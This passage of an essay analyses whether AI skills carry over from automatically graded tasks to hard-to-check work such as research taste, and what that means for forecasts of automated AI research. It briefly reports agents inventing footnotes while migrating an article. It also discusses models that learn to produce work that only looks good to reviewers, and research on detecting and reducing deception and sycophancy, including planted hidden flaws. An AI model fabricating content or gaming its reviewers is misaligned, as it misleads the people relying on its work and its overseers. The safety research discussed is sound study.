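Epoch AI also tried AI agents on three tasks from one employee's own job. The employee spent 30 to 60 minutes on each and then guessed when an AI would have an even chance of doing it well enough to use:

| Task | Result in February 2026 | Even chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuild an interactive website for an economic model | A working site with wrong predictions and missing features | late 2027 |
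| Write an article from survey results | So many small errors, even after two rounds of comments, that starting again seemed easier | late 2028 or early 2029 |
| Move a finished article from Google Docs to two websites | Copied the main text to one site but invented the footnotes | mid-2028 |

Some of these failures happened because the work was hard to check, but not all of them. This explanation fits the article best. The employee expected that task to take AI the longest, although it was easier for a person than the website. But anyone can check whether a footnote has been copied correctly, and the agents still failed at that, probably because they were poor at operating a computer through its screen. The agents in these trials are also well behind today's best ones.

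Harvey LAB, a more recent test from the legal software company Harvey, measures how well AI agents do realistic legal tasks. Todd reports that GPT-5.4 completed none of the tasks in March 2026 and that GPT-6.2 completed about 16% in November. The two results seem to come from different versions of the test, so changes to the tasks may account for some of the rise. A lawyer who can't tell in advance which tasks an agent will get right has to check all of them, so scores could keep rising for some time before agents saved lawyers much work.

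### Research tasks inside AI companies

AI companies now publish some figures on how well agents do the companies' own research. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents, working without human help, complete 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. They succeed at 79% of checks on training runs but fail 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the software that runs finished models. Checking that inference code is both correct and fast can require expensive trials on large computers, so it may be harder to test than it seems.

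Human help lets agents complete longer tasks. Fortune (2026) reports that more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully needed a person to intervene at least once. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had built an automated "research intern", which it defined as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction. People still chose the research priorities and judged which results to pursue.

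A 46% success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks suggests a 50% horizon of roughly two or three hours. Faisal reports a horizon of a working week on METR's tasks, which is more than ten times longer. In the spring, Greenblatt estimated a gap of only two to three times. The gap may have grown since then, but OpenAI and METR also choose their tasks and estimate human time differently, so the two figures aren't directly comparable.

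The gap looks even larger when models must succeed 80% of the time. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) estimated the METR horizons of OpenAI's and Google's models from their scores on Epoch AI's general index of capabilities. These estimates were 33 times longer than the horizon on real tasks inside OpenAI and 41 times longer than the horizon on real tasks inside Google. The figures imply that the 80% horizon on real work was about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

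The 80% horizon is very sensitive to tasks that no model could complete, for example because the instructions are incomplete. If 15% of a company's tasks are impossible, a model must succeed at 94% of the rest to succeed at 80% overall. With a β of 1, that cuts its 80% horizon from a quarter to a sixteenth of its 50% horizon. If 20% of the tasks are impossible, no model can have an 80% horizon. Naam's article includes a reply to this objection, but the ratios would be more informative if the companies published how many of their tasks a skilled employee could complete from the same instructions.

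Naam also found that OpenAI's 80% horizon on real work grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's trend would predict. This is more direct evidence of slower improvement than the maintainers' reviews, though it covers only a few months at one company. Researchers may also have given the agents harder tasks as they came to trust them, which would hide some of the improvement.

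## Which forecasts of AI progress depend on the answer?

Forecasts that AI will soon do most office jobs depend heavily on whether skills carry over from automatically graded tasks to other tasks, unless developers find another way to teach those. Forecasts that AI will speed up AI research depend on it less, because a program can check some of that research and a company can make up for a model's poor judgement by having it run more experiments. The hardest question is how soon AI will have the judgement to run an AI company's research once it can do all the coding there.

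### Skills that a model can't practise

In *Verifiability*, Karpathy gives three conditions for practising a task with reinforcement learning. The model must be able to restart from the same point and make many attempts, and a program must be able to score each one. Skills that don't meet these conditions depend on imitation or on generalisation, which he treats as a matter of luck. He therefore expects creative and strategic work to lag behind mathematics and code, though he gives no dates.

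The best reply to Karpathy's argument is that feedback can be useful without coming from a perfect automatic grader. Rubrics, forecasts with known outcomes and judges trained on expert ratings all let a model practise tasks that lack such a grader, although the scores are noisier. His argument explains why these skills lag, but it gives no way to estimate whether they lag by one year or twenty.

In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* (2026), the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel puts most weight on repetition. He calls a task "grindable" if developers can run many attempts in parallel in a simulator that restarts identically each time. His example is operating a computer through its screen, which models have improved at more slowly than coding, even though it is easy to check whether an order went through. Developers can give a thousand agents identical copies of a software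 project, but Amazon would block a thousand agents practising on its checkout page. Patel expects copies of popular websites to solve this problem, but nobody can copy an election or a court case.

The example is suggestive, but Patel mentions other possible causes. Pre-training includes much less high-quality visual material, and an hour of video takes up about a million tokens. So it is unclear how much of the slow progress comes from the lack of a simulator.

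In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel also points out that AI companies pay for environments that teach models to use a web browser or build financial models in Excel. He argues that this would be a waste of money if models could soon learn on the job as people do. He accepts that it is cheaper to teach a common skill like using a browser once than to have every copy of a model learn it separately, but he thinks most jobs depend on knowledge of one particular company. However, a company may train a model on spreadsheets simply because customers will pay for it this year, whatever its researchers believe about generalisation.

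By June 2026, Patel was describing how learning on the job might work. An agent would work alongside someone for a week, and that person would approve or reject the result. If the person approved, the developers would train the original model to make the same predictions as the copy that has the whole week in its memory. This method, on-policy self-distillation, needs no verifier. RLVR would then only have to produce a model competent enough to start work, and the model would learn the rest from experience.

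If Patel is right, weak transfer would delay broadly capable AI but not prevent it. But the method is unproven at this scale. Patel notes that successful products that learn from their users have had to learn the same thing from all of them. One code-completion tool, for example, does this from over 400 million requests a day. Approval after a week is also an imperfect reward, because a model could learn to produce work that looks good after a week but fails a month later.

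### Data that doesn't exist yet

Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, is more pessimistic about transfer. He accepts that AI may soon automate AI research, but doesn't think this would quickly lead to AI that is better than people at everything else. He argues that models become good at what they practise, and that for most tasks AI companies have nothing for them to practise on.

The internet contains a lot of writing about business and politics, but most of it is description and advice. It rarely records the steps someone took and what happened next. Reed compares training on such text to training a chess program on commentary instead of games. Code is an exception because the text of a program is the work itself.

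One reply is that better algorithms could learn from far less data. Reed answers that this doesn't help if there is no relevant data. He thinks simulation doesn't help much either, because researchers inside a data centre couldn't tell whether success in the simulation meant success outside it. Some of the information doesn't exist until people act. For example, a company finds out what customers will pay for a new product by offering it to them. An AI that improved itself only against tests would get better at the tests, which is an example of Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim for it.

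The strongest objection is that a model might not need the data in advance if it could learn quickly after its release. Reed replies that researchers would need a varied set of real problems to find out which learning algorithm works best. This seems too strong, because they could measure how many examples a model needs to learn an unfamiliar game or programming language, and then check whether the same algorithm helps with other subjects. They would still have to guess whether it would help with running a company.

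Reed also says he has seen no compelling evidence that reinforcement learning produces more than piecemeal gains. That claim is too strong, because the experiments on mathematics, code and science show some transfer between subjects. His argument is stronger for tasks such as negotiation, where nobody has shown much transfer from graded work.

### How quickly is the gap closing?

Todd thinks people who argue this way confuse AI being worse at a task with AI improving slowly at it. He estimates that AI is only a couple of years behind on tasks that are harder to check, and expects it to be superhuman at many of them after four more years of current trends. He thinks it could take as little as a year if AI finds much more efficient learning algorithms.

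Some of his evidence comes from what people pay for. Spending on AI for legal work roughly tripled in 2026. About 20% of books are now more than a quarter AI-generated, and they bring in about 10% of revenue. The hedge-fund manager Ken Griffin called AI's output mostly "garbage" in January, but four months later he said that agents were doing in hours or days what people with advanced degrees in finance used to do in weeks or months. These are signs that AI is useful, but sales also rise when a product is cheap, and law firms may be using AI mainly for work that is easy to check.

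A two-year lag stays constant only if both kinds of skill improve at the same pace. Suppose models take two years to move from one level of mathematical ability to the next, and four years to make the same improvement in judgement. If judgement reached the lower level two years after mathematics did, it will reach the higher level four years after mathematics does. Todd himself counts research taste, the skill that matters most for automating research, among those that may be improving more slowly.

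Todd's one-year scenario also conflicts with Reed's argument. Todd thinks discovering better learning algorithms is a verifiable task, while Reed doubts that anyone could verify it without deploying the model in the economy. To settle this, researchers would need to show that algorithms that learn new graded tasks quickly also learn ungraded ones quickly, and a result on one held-out subject wouldn't be enough to show that.

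Toby Ord expects reinforcement learning to bring mostly narrow gains, a view that lies between these positions. It leaves room for some transfer, but skills that cannot be graded automatically might then level off well below those that can. Patel also cites Ord's estimate that reinforcement learning would need about a million times as much computing power to produce a gain like the one between successive GPT generations. Even if companies increased that computing power tenfold every year, a million-fold increase would take six years.

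Ord had to base his estimate on a few charts that OpenAI had published, and progress since then makes it look too pessimistic for graded tasks. That doesn't refute his expectation about other tasks, because models could need fewer resources to improve than he thought and still improve mainly on graded tasks.

Ryan Greenblatt, writing for Redwood Research in spring 2026, has a fairly short timeline even though he thinks taste doesn't carry over well from one field to another. He thinks it comes mostly from pre-training or from reinforcement learning in the field itself, and that pre-training progresses perhaps two to three times more slowly than AI as a whole. By then, he had almost doubled his estimate of the chance that AI would fully automate AI research by the end of 2028, from around 15% to a little under 30%.

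The two views are compatible because speed and persistence can partly make up for poor taste. When Greenblatt tried to automate small safety projects, the agents' poor judgement was the biggest obstacle. He often got around it by having them do the project much more thoroughly, including work of little value. He also thinks much progress at AI companies comes from fairly uninteresting research, so a very fast engineer with mediocre taste would speed up that progress considerably.

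Greenblatt puts the chance of "parity" by the end of 2028 at 30%, and the chance of full automation by then at perhaps 26%. Parity means that a company would rather dismiss its human researchers than go back to the AI of 2020. Full automation means that dismissing them would slow research by only about 5%. His median date for parity was early 2031.

*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Greenblatt had predicted AI would speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. METR's estimate for Anthropic in November was much higher. Taste may be improving faster than Greenblatt thought, or AI research may need less of it.

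### From automated coding to research taste

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, turns these disagreements into numbers. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) describes a simulation with three stages:

1. AI automates coding. The stage ends with an "automated coder", which can replace a company's whole coding staff.
2. AI automates research taste. The stage ends with a "superhuman AI researcher", which has the taste of the best human researcher and makes all the others unnecessary.
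3. AI improves itself without human researchers, until it reaches superintelligence or the improvements run out.

Automated coding lets a company test more ideas, and better taste helps it choose which ones to test. Suppose a company tests 100 ideas a month and two turn out to be useful. Automated coding might let it test 200 and find four useful ones before it runs out of chips for experiments. Writing code faster would then no longer help, but choosing better ideas would. If one idea in 25 worked instead of one in 50, the same 200 experiments would produce eight useful results.

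The length of the second stage depends on how much automated coding speeds up research, how good the AI's taste already is when coding is automated, and how quickly its taste improves after that. Transfer could affect the last two. If training on code also teaches a model to choose good experiments, the automated coder will begin the second stage with most of the taste it needs. If not, the taste has to come from pre-training or direct training, and the stage could last for years. Forecasters who agree on when coding will be automated could therefore still disagree widely about how long the second stage will last.

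In December 2025, Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, gave a 30% chance that AI would go from automated coding to superintelligence in less than a year, and a 60% chance of less than three years. The group has since revised its forecast of the coding stage several times. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026), Daniel Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of how long a coding time horizon takes to double from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland shortened his from 5.5 to 4.5. Kokotajlo's median date for the automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028.

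It was never clear what time horizon an automated coder would need. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026) added a method based on how much AI speeds up a company's programmers. The method extends the trend in the speed-up minus one, so a programmer who works 1.5 times as fast with AI today would work 2, 3 and then 5 times as fast after successive doublings. It uses a measure of usefulness instead of a test score, but it still measures coding.

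### Why the forecast changed in November 2026

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* on 10 November that they all now expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. Kokotajlo, the member of the group with the shortest timelines, had earlier given a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029.

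The main reason was a METR report, which estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before and that AI caused roughly 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues take this to mean that AI was speeding up progress 1.7-fold. (On a logarithmic scale, 80% of a doubling is 2^0.8, or 1.74.) Three months earlier, even in Kokotajlo's version of the model, the chance of an effect that large by November was less than 4%.

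They then forecast the superhuman AI researcher in several ways:

| Method | Forecast |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the speed-up that researchers say they get from AI | mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much of its research is automated | late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in speed-up per point of general capability | July or December 2027 |
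| Run the full model and keep only the runs that match a 1.7-fold effect | February 2027 |

The last method is the most relevant to transfer because it infers AI's research taste from the size of the speed-up. In most of the runs that reach a 1.7-fold effect by November 2026, AI already has good research taste. In the median case, its taste matched that of a median human researcher in September. But the speed-up could have another cause, such as many cheap experiments. The model would then overestimate AI's current taste, and the February 2027 forecast would be too early. When Lifland and colleagues also required the runs to match a smaller effect in May, the forecasts moved later.

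Direct tests of taste are less encouraging. Models still choose between safety proposals less reliably than people do. Newsroom America reports that in METR's November tests, they also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. None of these tests covers the everyday choices that make up most AI research, so they don't rule out the level of taste the forecasting model implies. Lifland and colleagues say their analysis of why the earlier forecast was wrong is highly preliminary.

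### How much of AI research is cheap to check?

If AI research consisted mostly of cheaply checked work, a company could automate it even with little transfer. Greenblatt sorted some of the work in this way, and the table follows his account:

| Mostly cheap to check | Could go either way | Expensive to check, or dependent on judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Writing a faster version of an experiment from a precise specification | Building training environments | Making a full-scale training run more efficient |
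| Building well-specified internal tools | Collecting and processing data | Thinking of new ideas |
| Testing prompts against a good, cheap benchmark | | Setting up large experiments and interpreting the results |

Greenblatt concludes that little current AI research is both easy to check and possible without new ideas. He expected AI that excelled only at such work to produce a moderate speed-up before something else held the company back. Computing power is the most likely limit. An AI that learned more from each expensive experiment than the best human researchers do would, in effect, already have better research taste than theirs.

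Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) gives a fuller list, dividing the work of an AI company into six categories and more than sixty tasks, such as watching a training run for problems. It rates each task from 0, where AI adds nothing, to 5, where AI does the work with little or no human involvement. It makes especially fine divisions among tasks that need taste, because people disagree about how soon AI will automate them.

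These ratings describe how much AI already does, not how easy the work is to check. Counting the easy-to-check tasks wouldn't show how much of AI research is easy to check either, because one of the sixty tasks might take up a third of researchers' time. But someone could use the list to find out, by rating how easy each task is to check and asking researchers how long they spend on it. If the automation ratings then rose as quickly for the hard-to-check tasks as for the others, that would be good evidence against a lasting gap.

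METR's study looked at the process from the outside. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), researchers examined internal data and interviewed staff. They measured progress with a version of Epoch AI's general capability index. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, and Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, report the main estimates:

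| Estimate | Recent pace, compared with before October 2025 |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of the index | 1.9 times (1.5 to 2.8) |
| Same index, other ways of analysing the benchmarks | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Including models from other companies | 1.4 times |
| Overall judgement of most of the team | about 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them |

METR limits its conclusion to "well-specified tasks", so the study can't show that Anthropic's models are improving twice as fast at judgement. It does suggest that AI can greatly speed up research that involves a lot of judgement, as long as people supply some of it.

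Outsiders can't check this properly. METR says Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, but according to Mowshowitz, Anthropic also redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. That is unfortunate because a shortage of good judgement is one of the bottlenecks readers would most like to know about.

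In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) calculates how much faster researchers must work to double the pace of progress. Progress comes partly from better software and partly from more computing power for training. If software supplied half of the earlier progress, it must advance three times as fast for the total to double. If it supplied two-thirds, 2.5 times as fast is enough. To allow for uncertainty about AI's contribution, Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 times.

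Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that labour and computing power matter about equally:

pace of software progress ∝ √(labour × computing power for experiments)

If computing power stays the same, labour must therefore increase by the square of the change in pace, or 4 to 9 times. Ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so Cotra raises the figure to about 10, with a lot of uncertainty. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said that AI made them about 12 times as fast, though METR treats this as very loose evidence.

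If a tenfold speed-up is even roughly right, AI can be leaving only a small part of the work untouched. Suppose researchers used to spend 20% of their time on judgements that AI can't speed up. Even if everything else now took no time, they would work at most five times as fast. For a tenfold speed-up, that share must be below 10%, so either hard-to-check judgement never took up much of researchers' time, or AI now helps with it, or people need less of it than before.

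Some evidence supports the last possibility. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up, and now try many more ideas. Choosing ideas carefully matters less when each takes minutes to try, but it still matters for the largest training runs, which a company can't repeat many times.

Even on a task that is very easy to check, a newer model can bring only a moderate gain. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which people had eight hours to make a fine-tuning script run faster, and were randomly assigned to use either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. The pilot didn't compare either group with people working without AI, so it can't confirm or refute a tenfold total speed-up from AI.

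### An illustration: four doublings

Simple arithmetic shows how much the rate of transfer could matter. Suppose an agent can complete half of the hard-to-check research tasks that take a person 2.5 hours, and a company wants it to do the same for tasks that take a 40-hour week. That is a 16-fold increase, or four doublings. Suppose also that horizons on graded tasks double every four months, as Kokotajlo estimated in April. Then

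months needed = 4 doublings × 4 months ÷ r

where r is the pace on hard-to-check tasks as a share of the pace on graded ones. The third column of the table counts from December 2026. The last column assumes that AI progress as a whole doubles in speed every year.

| Pace on hard-to-check tasks | Months needed | Date | Months needed if progress keeps accelerating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as on graded tasks (full transfer) | 16 | April 2028 | 14 |
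| Half | 32 | August 2029 | 22 |
| A tenth | 160 | April 2040 | about 46 |

The difference between full transfer and one-tenth transfer is 12 years at a constant pace and less than three with acceleration. This is one reason forecasters who expect AI to speed up its own development worry less about transfer. But the dates in the last column depend on progress continuing to accelerate while judgement lags behind. If poor judgement slows the research itself, the acceleration will fade and the dates will move back towards those in the third column.

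Transfer also isn't the only source of improvement. If pre-training alone improves judgement at a half to a third of the overall pace, as Greenblatt suggests, the four doublings would take 32 to 48 months with no transfer at all. Direct training with rubrics or expert ratings could shorten this further. For the 160-month figure to be right, transfer, pre-training and direct training would all have to contribute very little. (Leech's guess that spillover is below 10% compared gains in scores, so it doesn't imply a tenth of the pace here.)

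The doublings may not be equally hard. Greenblatt thinks they get easier once a model can detect and fix its own mistakes. They are much less likely to get easier on tasks where the model can't detect its mistakes. If Ord is right about narrow gains, progress might stop after two doublings, and no constant rate would describe it.

Task length may also be the wrong way to measure judgement. A researcher can choose a bad project in five minutes and waste six months on it. A company may not need all four doublings if its staff keep choosing the projects. AI research would then be much faster but not fully automated.

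### Is safety research harder to automate?

Weak transfer would be more dangerous if it slowed safety research more than research that makes AI more capable. A developer can train a new model and see whether its scores go up, but the surest test of a safety measure may be too dangerous to run. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* warns against relying on human reviewers' opinions in place of such tests, since training on those opinions could teach an AI to write research that only looks good.

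How serious this is depends partly on how much experiments with today's models reveal about far more capable ones. It also depends on whether progress towards measurable safety goals helps with goals nobody can measure, which is another form of the transfer question. Baig and colleagues cite forecasting the risks of future AI systems and detecting deception as examples of work without a verifiable reward. Detecting deception lacks one because it requires a researcher to know what a model believes and intends.

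The asymmetry is only partial, because capabilities research needs taste too and some safety research is easy to score. In August 2026, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues reported in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* that AI agents at Anthropic had reduced ten failures, including deception and sycophancy, in small open models. The agents' best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers. Greenblatt expects AI to soon be able to do many weeks of mostly well-specified safety research.

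This only partly answers the question, because researchers already knew how to measure all ten failures, so the agents could try a method, look at the score and try again. The results don't show that AI can recognise a new kind of failure or decide which failure matters most. Researchers can make more of the work measurable by training a model to hide a flaw and testing whether an AI investigator finds it. They would then have to find out whether an investigator that is good at finding planted flaws also finds flaws that nobody planted.
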